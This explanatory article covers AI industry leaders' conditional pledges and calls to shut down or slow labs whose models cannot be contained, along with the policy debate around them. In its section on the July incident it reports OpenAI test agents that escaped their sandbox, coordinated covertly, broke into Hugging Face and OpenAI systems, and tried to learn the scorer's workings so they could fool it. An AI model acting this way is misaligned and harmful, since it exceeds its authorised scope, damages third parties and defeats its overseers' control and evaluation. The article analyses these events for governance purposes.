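# Conditional calls by AI industry leaders to shut down labs whose models cannot be shown safe, and how they are received

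## The statements and the events that prompted them

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips are used to train and run the largest AI models. In an interview published on 23 September 2026, he said that if AI labs say they have no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". Dellinger (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*, quotes the whole sentence, which applies only if the labs say that a model will get out when they test it and that it will damage the world.

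The heads of two companies that train such models have made related promises about their own work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

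### Labs and the stages of their work

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The word "lab" is a little out of date, because these companies grew quickly out of research organisations and may now be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Asking one to close is therefore a large demand.

A model goes through roughly three stages: training, internal testing and release. In training, developers run it through huge amounts of text and then through practice tasks (called reinforcement learning), adjusting it as they go so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. In internal testing, staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, often inside a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything real. At release, customers get access and the company adds safeguards such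 as filters and monitoring. In practice, labs also test models while still training them, and they keep some models for research and never release them.

"Do not release" applies only to the last stage of development. Huang's example was a robotaxi that engineers should not ship because they have no idea how to make it meet the safety standard expected on the road. The company loses a product, and its engineers go back to work on the problem. Closing the lab also ends training and testing, as well as the income from whatever the lab already sells. That demand makes sense only if a model can do serious harm before release, while it exists only on the company's own machines.

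According to *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview by 冷眸 (2026), the New York Times podcast host Klein asked Huang what labs should do if they do not know how to align their systems. Huang said they should not release the product. He spoke of closing labs only after Klein replied that the system at issue was still an experiment.

Containment means keeping a model under test from affecting anything outside the test environment. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend, by means they would accept. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang used both words for what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and that he described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Success at one can partly make up for failure at the other, but at OpenAI both failed at once. A badly aligned model in a sealed sandbox can do little damage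 beyond ruining the test, and a well-aligned model would not look for a way out of an insecure sandbox.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The models worked as agents, which the broadcaster DW defines as autonomous software systems that carry out tasks to achieve specific goals. To find the upper limit of their ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that keep its public models from helping with such attacks. It gave the agents no direct internet access and intended to isolate them from one another.

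Some of the problems may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and agents stuck on a problem rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the open internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets. (Nvidia now owns the company, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).) They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform. They also used a handful of accounts on other services. Between 13 and 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

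Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, before anyone there or at OpenAI knew where it had come from. Its disclosure, reproduced in Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026), called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before". An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff traced the intrusion to their own agents the next day, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. The first finding listed in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is that OpenAI went about a week without knowing that its agents had broken into another company. One OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much that mattered.

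OpenAI found no effect from the incident on its customers' data or its products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but worried that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

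In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and explained it as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The explanation changed in August, when OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR published separate reports. In METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They already had a way to produce the answers before it began. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. Many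 agents noted that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joined anyway; OpenAI found a few that refused.

METR's account is the closest thing to an outside view, but its investigators acknowledge its limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the earlier trouble in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

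It is harder to say whether the incident showed a lab that could not contain its experiments or one that had not taken enough care. OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot", leaned towards lack of care. It had not applied the safeguards of its public products to this test. When it later ran the test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results favour Huang's view that this was an engineering problem, but they are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring after learning from the incident. Axios was more pessimistic, reporting in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that labs can no longer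 guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent a repeat. Even so, Huang's condition was "no way", which is much stronger than "no guarantee".

The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so even a well-enforced rule against releasing unsafe products would not have stopped it.

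### Calls, pledges and their four parts

Huang's sentence about the labs is a conditional call, meaning a statement that other companies should stop if a stated condition holds. Amodei made a conditional pledge, which says the speaker's own company will stop under such a condition. One person can make both. According to 冷眸, when Klein asked what would happen if a company lost control of the technology it was building, Huang promised to close Nvidia if it ever came to that. Altman and Brockman did both in one passage, making their commitment and then writing that every frontier lab should be willing to make it.

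Calls and pledges have four parts: who must stop, what must stop, the condition meant to trigger the stop, and who judges whether that condition has been met. If a speaker leaves a part unstated, someone will have to specify it before anything stops. The four statements quoted so far compare as follows.

| Statement | Who must stop | What must stop | Trigger | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang on the labs | AI labs | The whole lab | The labs say they cannot contain their experiments, and that these will damage the world | The labs, by admitting it |
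| Huang on Nvidia | Nvidia | The whole company | Nvidia is out of control | Not stated |
| Amodei | Anthropic | Not spelled out; the context is AI development | Anthropic no longer believes that it can build AI safely | Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman | OpenAI, and ideally every frontier lab | Building superintelligence | Building it would surrender human control | Not stated in the pledge itself |

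None of the four names an outside judge. Huang's call depends on a lab confessing, which no lab has an obvious reason to do, and the "we" who would then shut the labs down could be the companies, a government or the public. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a lab who would, among other things, check whether it keeps its safety commitments. But the pledge to stop depends on what "we" at Anthropic believe.

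Changing one part of a statement can make it a quite different demand. In August, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026), Huang said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The trigger is close to the one he gave in September, but the remedy is much milder, because pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

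In these months, the industry mostly asked for pacing, not closure. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a letter on the subject, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Amodei's September essay was also a plan for pacing, and Altman committed OpenAI to the part about embedded evaluators within hours, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In November, Amodei also disclosed a delay to Anthropic's own training, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

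| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents get out of their test environment and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Bailey |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier labs publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Nolan |
| August | Huang says labs that feel out of control should pace themselves | Dina |
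| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the incident | Forlini |
| 11 September | Joe Benton, formerly on a safety team at Anthropic, explains in public why he left | ABC News |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman commits OpenAI to embedded evaluators | ABC News |
| By 19 September | Huang tells CBS there is zero risk that AI ends the world by 2030 | Dina |
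| 23 September | The New York Times publishes Klein's interview with Huang | Dina |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes the second part of the essay and discloses a training delay | Lotz |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on superintelligence | Faisal |

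## Jensen Huang: labs that cannot contain their models should close

Klein interviewed Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, and they spent much of the conversation on OpenAI's escaped agents. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning that month about the dangers of their own technology. Huang said that if they believed their warnings, they already had the power to act on them. He did not say they were wrong to care about safety.

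### The case he made to Klein

In Huang's robotaxi example, engineers cannot get a car to handle a difficult road condition. They cannot just write a rule for it, because they train such cars rather than program them. His answer, which Dellinger quotes, was "Don't ship it." Huang concedes the labs' best excuse, that nobody fully understands how to make a trained system behave, but replies that not knowing how to fix a machine has never justified selling it.

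Huang also argued that the labs are "companies with agency" and that their chief executives have agency too. If he believed one of his own products was unsafe, he said, holding it back would be "completely in my ability, my power and my responsibility", and he would have an incentive to do so. TechSpot quotes him as refusing to believe that some 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to launch untested products. He called for closing a lab, rather than just withholding a product, only if testing itself is dangerous and nobody can make it safe. In that case, he said, the damage to humanity would be too great, and the company would face civil and perhaps criminal liability.

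Huang did not expect labs to have to close. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese news report by 董 on the interview, says he regards AI as software that pursues an objective someone has given it and has no will of its own. He therefore thinks engineers can make it safe with ordinary methods such as isolation and sandboxing. He also told Klein that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, because testing and alignment are part of AI progress.

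Huang offers Nvidia as evidence that companies can work this way. He said it puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a chip does what its designers meant) and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable. Dina reports that he expects the labs' balance to reverse and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia would presumably sell much of that computing power. The percentages are Huang's own round figures, and chips are an easier case. A mistake in a chip is very expensive once a factory has made a million copies, and chip designers have a specification to check their work against, while nobody has written a full specification of how a language model should behave.

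Still, the proposal would change more than it seems to. If a lab that spends $10 billion a year cut capability work from 80% to 20% of its budget, its spending on that work would fall from $8 billion to $2 billion. Unless its budget quadrupled, the lab would slow down, which is what Amodei had asked for eleven days earlier.

Huang is not against regulation but considers the current debate a "distraction", according to Roach (2026) in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. He told Klein that there are already plenty of laws and regulations and that people should apply them. The week before, at a Salesforce conference, he had opposed new laws written specifically for AI, according to IANS's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026). He did support outside safety auditors, which are also requested in the employees' letter on pacing.

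Huang objected most to labs asking for relief from the law. He said he had never before heard a chief executive ask for exemptions from antitrust and product liability law to control the company's own pace. The antitrust request makes more sense than he allowed. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face a lawsuit over such an agreement. Relief from product liability, if any lab has asked for it, is much harder to defend because it would weaken one of the few existing reasons for a company to be careful.

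Huang's case is appealing largely because it rests on few assumptions. Nobody has to settle how likely a catastrophe is before applying it. A lab may carry on if it thinks it can test its models safely and must stop if it thinks it cannot, without waiting for a new agency or a treaty. Huang also leaves the burden on the company that makes the model, which is where most people would want it.

### What he had said earlier in September

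On Monday 14 September, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference hosted by the All-In podcast, when President Trump telephoned him. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that the talk of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Huang was more moderate. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he advised any AI company that feels "out of control" to slow its work down or pause it. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same remark. Dina's headline mistakenly dates the event to August, but Scribner's report appeared on the day it took place.

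Huang also praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. But he thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

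Four days later he sounded much less patient. In the first part of an interview with CBS, he urged companies to push forward despite the warnings and put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0% (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). Hong (2026) quotes more of the interview in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, including Huang's view that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Huang called safety concerns legitimate, but people who predict the end of the world while building the technology made no sense to him, and he concluded that they must have some other motive.

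Dina took this as a hardening of Huang's position. On CBS he also said that the industry should go as fast as it can irrespective of anyone else, so on that reading he had moved within weeks from something close to the labs' pacing proposals to their opposite. With the date corrected, the gap is four days, and it seems more likely that he held both views at once. The two views are compatible. He thinks each company should go only as fast as it safely can, but he rejects a common speed limit that would make one company wait for another.

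The 0% is harder to defend. Dina points out that when Huang earlier called the predictions "not grounded in science", he was making a claim about evidence, whereas 0% is a claim about probability. If nobody has good evidence about a risk, it is reasonable to be unsure of its size, but not to be certain that it is zero. The labs publish risk estimates and safety frameworks, and none of them puts the risk at zero.

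The figure also affects how to read Huang's call to shut the labs. He does not strictly contradict himself, because ending the world by 2030 is narrower than damaging it. But he also thinks engineers can solve containment, so he does not expect any lab to be able to say truthfully that there is "no way" to contain its models. His call therefore depends on a condition he believes to be false. It is mainly a challenge to the labs to act on their warnings or drop them, and he probably expects them to do neither.

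### The argument in steps

The challenge can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company can hold back whatever it believes to be unsafe.
2. Liability for the damage gives it a strong reason to do so.
3. The labs say that their work could be catastrophic, and they carry on with it.
4. So either they do not believe their own warnings, or they are neglecting their duty.

On CBS Huang leaned towards disbelief, though he said that he did not know what the labs' motives were.

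A company can hold back a product, even if the competitive pressure described in the employees' letter makes that harder. The problem is the word "believes", because a company can act only on dangers it knows about. In July, OpenAI was slow to find out what its own agents had done. A company that earns money from a product also has some reason not to look too hard for problems with it.

A chief executive's power also lasts only as long as the job. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that Huang resigned in November and that Nvidia's board brought him back on the 23rd, less than two weeks later. If he had stayed away, the power to hold back an unsafe product, which he described to Klein, would have passed to a successor, who might have used it differently.

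The premise about agency also applies to Nvidia. Labs need its chips, and by 董's account Huang said that Nvidia would never supply computing power to systems that people take no part in evaluating. So he accepts that a supplier can refuse a customer on safety grounds. If he came to believe that a lab could not contain its models, he could stop selling to it without waiting for the lab to admit the problem. That would be a more practical version of his call, and he has the power to carry it out, at least for new chips.

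The labs were still training models when Huang spoke, but their warnings are mostly about models that do not exist yet. After July, for instance, Amodei worried about what a more capable group of agents would do. A developer can consistently work on today's models and warn about later ones, provided it has some idea of where it would stop. The later models may not be far off. Dellinger notes that Amodei has suggested swarms of agents could threaten the whole internet within months.

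The argument is weakest in its conclusion, which leaves out a third possibility. A lab may believe its warnings and also believe that closing would make things worse, since less careful rivals would carry on without it. That belief may be mistaken, and it is certainly convenient, but someone who holds it sincerely is neither lying nor obviously neglecting a duty. Huang leaves this possibility out because he denies that anyone is forcing the labs to continue.

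He also treats safety as a yes-or-no matter. Nobody has built a car that cannot crash, so robotaxi makers wait only until the risk is low enough by some accepted standard. A lab that puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent cannot honestly say either that everything is under control or that there is no way to contain its experiments. Most of the disagreement about AI concerns labs in this position, and it is unclear how Huang's two rules apply to them.

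### Where liability stops working

Liability is supposed to make a company careful by making it pay for the harm it causes, which works as long as the company can pay. Shareholders can usually lose only what they invested, so any damage beyond the company's value falls on other people. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the full damages a court awards against it.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is considering an experiment that is worth $30 billion to it but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. The lab can lose at most $1 trillion, however, so its own expected cost is only $10 billion, and its victims would go without the other $9 trillion. A lab guided only by its liability would run the experiment, because its shareholders could expect to gain $20 billion, even though the world as a whole, shareholders included,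 could expect to lose $70 billion.

On the same numbers, the experiment stops being worthwhile for a lab with $1 trillion to lose when the risk reaches 3%, because its expected loss is then $30 billion. It stops being worthwhile for the world when the total expected damage reaches $30 billion.

| Damage if the experiment goes wrong | Highest chance of disaster worth accepting, for the world | Highest chance of disaster worth accepting, for the lab |
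|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 30% | 30% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 3% |
| $10 trillion | 0.3% | 3% |
| $100 trillion | 0.03% | 3% |

The two columns match up to $1 trillion, and in that range Huang is right that the lab has every reason to be careful. Beyond that, the lab's limit stays the same however bad the disaster gets, because the lab cannot lose more than $1 trillion. The amount it would spend on precautions is capped for the same reason. In the $10 trillion case, a $15 billion safeguard that removed the whole 1% risk would save the world an expected $100 billion, but the lab would not buy it because it would save only an expected $10 billion.

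This is also a generous assumption about liability, because it has victims always winning in court. If they had only a 50% chance of proving the lab was at fault, the lab's expected cost would halve. In the most extreme case that people in the field warn about, human extinction, there would be no lawsuits.

The robotaxi comparison fails here. A large company can pay for the crashes its cars cause, so the prospect of paying keeps it reasonably careful. OpenAI could also easily pay for the July break-in, which did minimal economic damage. Liability works much better for incidents like that one than for the disasters that would justify closing a lab.

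Criminal liability is the stronger part of Huang's argument. An executive can go to prison however much the company is worth, and the labs' public warnings might help a prosecutor show that the labs knew the risk and went ahead. But a prosecutor usually has to prove what a person knew or intended, and in July the agents planned the attack without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

Courts also act mostly after harm has occurred, whereas Huang wants a lab to close before its experiment damages the world. A judge can order a company to stop something dangerous, but somebody has to bring the case first, and most of the evidence would be inside the lab. Hong reports that Trump shares the view that existing civil and criminal law is enough. That view would be more convincing if outside auditors, whom Huang supports, could see the evidence and had someone to report it to.

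### Whether July already met his condition

OpenAI had lost control of an experiment two months before the interview, and the models got out. This did not meet Huang's condition for closing a lab as he worded it, because the models did not damage the world and OpenAI never said that it had no way to contain them. Huang responded that the incident had exposed two engineering problems, one of containment and one of alignment.

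Huang has a good case on containment, since OpenAI's later tests suggest that its usual safeguards would have helped a great deal. Alignment looks less simple than he made it sound, because many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Getting a model to stay within its limits is therefore harder than telling it what they are, and whether engineers can do this reliably is one of the main disagreements between Huang and the labs.

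In Huang's robotaxi example, engineers who can solve a problem still keep the car off the road until they have solved it. Applied to July, the same rule would have OpenAI suspend its most dangerous tests until it could show that the sandbox held. That is a stronger step than withholding a product but weaker than closing the lab, and it is fairly close to what he said at the All-In Summit about companies that feel out of control. This rule may be the most useful part of his position, because a lab could follow it without first declaring its own work hopeless.

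### Klein's objections and the response in the press

Klein doubted that the labs could police themselves. He cited the employees' letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, and its claim that no company can easily slow down alone. Huang rejected the premise and repeated that nobody was making the labs ship anything untested. His reply addresses product releases, but the letter is about the pace of development, and a lab can race its rivals for a year without releasing anything.

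Klein also asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who puts the chance that AI destroys society at 10%. Huang called it irresponsible to say so. He reminded Klein that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, and said that demand for them has grown instead. That is a fair reason to trust Hinton's forecasts a little less, but it doesn't support a forecast of zero. If experts find it so hard to predict AI's effect on a single profession, Huang should be less sure of his own forecast too.

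In the press, Dellinger found "don't ship it" a reasonable conclusion but disliked the reasons for it. Huang seemed to trust the free market to protect humanity, and Dellinger would have preferred to hear that human life is worth more than profit. This is slightly unfair, since Huang mentioned the harm to humanity before he mentioned shareholders. A better objection is that, although Huang may well care about humanity first, he relies mostly on liability to restrain the labs, and liability is the weakest restraint in the cases that worry people most.

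Other outlets contrasted Huang's confidence with his customers' alarm. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity at about the same time. Ruberry also summarised the call as applying to labs that insist their products cannot be controlled, although Huang said only that such products should be withheld. TechSpot went further and reported him as saying that companies unable to control the systems they are building should stop developing them. That threshold is much lower than Huang's, which required both an admission from the lab and danger to the world, and it would have required OpenAI to stop in July.

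## Heads of AI labs: we would stop if we had to, but slowing is better

Huang wanted the labs to act on their warnings or drop them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI would answer that they are acting on them, by slowing down and by asking governments to slow everyone else. They also say they would stop altogether if things got bad enough, but they disagree about what counts as bad enough. It is often unclear whether a given statement is a promise, a wish or a request.

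### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. He thought this was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a swarm that could take over the internet might be only 6 to 12 months away, and that its botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker) could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

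Huang's view that the problems exposed in July were ordinary engineering ones answers the worry about swarms fairly well, since a lab can improve its sandbox without slowing down training. It answers the worry about self-improvement less well, because even good engineers will fall behind if models improve faster than they can be tested.

Slowing down only helps if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the idea first became prominent, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very much. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, so he thinks even an extra year or two of research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

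This is probably too hard on the people who wanted a pause in 2023. Researchers might not have learned much from the models available then, but governments could have used the time to pass laws and train inspectors, both of which Amodei now wants done quickly.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab lets in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the other labs.
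2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, and progress would "still seem fast".

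Only the first step bound Anthropic. In September it promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, whose presence does not in itself slow development, and asked governments and rivals to help limit the pace of development. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) described this as the first time a lab had committed to unilateral measures without coordination, but called the measures modest. Both judgments seem fair.

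Rivals answered the same day. Altman adopted the embedded evaluators and promised to share more soon, while Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has a large AI business, wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News. Musk committed to nothing, and Altman committed only to the step that Anthropic had already taken, so neither accepted a limit on his own company's speed.

### Why he rejects a pause

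In January 2026, by Puel's account, Amodei thought that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind about slowing, but in the second part of his essay he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds a pledge, in brackets, to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

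The benefits matter to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Delaying a cure can cause deaths, but a year's delay causes the same number whether the labs pause or slow down, so this reason also counts against his own proposal.

More surprisingly, the same is true of the argument about authoritarian states. Suppose labs in democratic countries are six months ahead of their rivals, and the rivals keep their current pace whatever happens.

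| What the leading labs do | Time until rivals catch up | Progress the leaders have given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 6 months | 6 months |
| Go at half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Go at three-quarters speed | 24 months | 6 months |

In general, if the lead is L months and the leaders slow to a fraction s of their old speed, the rivals catch up after L / (1 − s) months. By then the leaders have given up L months of progress, whatever s is, so a milder slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay.

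Fear of authoritarian states is a reason to limit the total delay, but it does not by itself favour slowing over pausing. Slowing lets researchers study more capable models along the way, which matters a great deal if Amodei is right about how much they can learn from them. But pausing keeps the models from becoming more dangerous while researchers study them.

The sum also shows why Amodei needs the international part of his plan. If the lead is shorter than the year or two he wants, the remaining time has to come from rivals slowing down too. They might slow somewhat anyway if they depend on copying the leaders. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, and he welcomed a hotline it has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

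### What the pledge in brackets commits Anthropic to

The pledge is stronger than it looks in one respect. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely, and he does not make this conditional on competitors stopping too. He says this even though authoritarian states would still be building AI, which would still give him a reason to carry on.

The trigger is very hard to reach, however. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and even ten dangerous models would not refute that belief, because engineers could always hope that the next method would work. He also thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build the technology, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. Someone who thinks this way will tend to blame an accident on bad choices rather than conclude that safe AI is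 impossible.

The pledge also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company does well and its rivals copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks that by setting such examples, Anthropic can make AI less risky overall than if the company did not exist. This reasoning is about whether Anthropic reduces the risk, whereas the pledge concerns whether AI can be safe at all.

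Suppose Anthropic believed that AI could not be made safe, but also that its rivals would build it anyway, and more carelessly without Anthropic's example. Its pledge to stop would then conflict with the theory of the race to the top, which would favor continuing. The pledge only matters if Anthropic would keep it in that case. Amodei's wording suggests that it would, but a remark in brackets is not enough to settle the question.

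He gave much more space to legislation, for which he proposed five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- they must test the models and submit to audits
- they must let in embedded evaluators
- speed limits must keep AI from taking over the whole work of improving itself
- the frontier as a whole must advance at a controlled pace

The speed limits and the pacing would restrict development directly, while the other three would mainly produce information about it. Anthropic has started on a voluntary version. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it has put off training its next model.

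Amodei's demands on government have grown quickly. In June he wanted mandatory testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also said more aggressive regulation might become necessary if AI systems became more of a threat. Five months later he was proposing such regulation.

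### Altman and Brockman on human control

OpenAI's statement of 30 November begins by saying that people should remain in control of the future. Altman and Brockman give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Despite their sentence about never building superintelligence, they fully intend to continue their work, and consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

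Taken alone, the sentence expresses a preference for giving up superintelligence over giving up human control, and OpenAI hopes to avoid both. Altman and Brockman then call it a commitment, so it is reasonable to hold them to it. But a preference between two outcomes is little guide to what to do when the outcome is uncertain. Most people would rather stay at home than crash their car, and they still drive to work. When OpenAI would stop depends on how large a chance of losing control it would accept.

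They ask the other labs to make the same commitment and to agree on shared limits. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place or stop. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

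Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He overstates this a little, because a limit that rises only when a lab has proved something difficult is still a limit. But he is right that there is no limit in practice until somebody chooses a first value and a judge.

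In principle, OpenAI goes further than Anthropic. Faisal reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". On this view, a lab could solve alignment completely and still have to hold back. Under Amodei's pledge, a lab that had learned to build AI safely would have no reason to stop. Accepting a limit even on aligned models is a substantial concession for a company whose business depends on smarter ones.

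The word "control" needs more explanation. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman has said control could pass to AI by accident or by design. OpenAI can easily promise not to hand over control on purpose, but an accident is harder to rule out because the company would have to see it coming. According to the same report, Altman and Brockman agree that ceding control would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and the safeguards. If so, the pledge's two signatories might disagree about whether its trigger had been met.

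It is also unclear whose control they mean. If a single company controlled a superintelligence, humanity as a whole would still not control its own future. If OpenAI's commitment refers to control by humanity as a whole, it would also rule out a superintelligence that obeyed only OpenAI. Some of Altman's statements support this wider reading, since he regards concentration of power as one of the two main dangers of AI.

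OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to differ on self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved in the process. Amodei wrote that month that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The difference may be smaller in practice, since he says the process has begun at Anthropic too, and the law he proposes would prevent only "full" self-improvement.

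### What they told the Security Council

On 23 September, the day the New York Times published Huang's interview, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that France called the meeting, the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Altman agreed with Huang that winning a competitive race was no reason for rash decisions. He said OpenAI did not believe it was "locked in a race" that prevented it from holding back, and that it had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. This seems to conflict with the employees' letter, which says no company can easily slow down alone, and with OpenAI's argument in November that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. Both positions can be true if a lab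 can accept a delay of a few weeks but not a few years. Altman would be easier to believe if he said roughly how long a delay OpenAI could accept.

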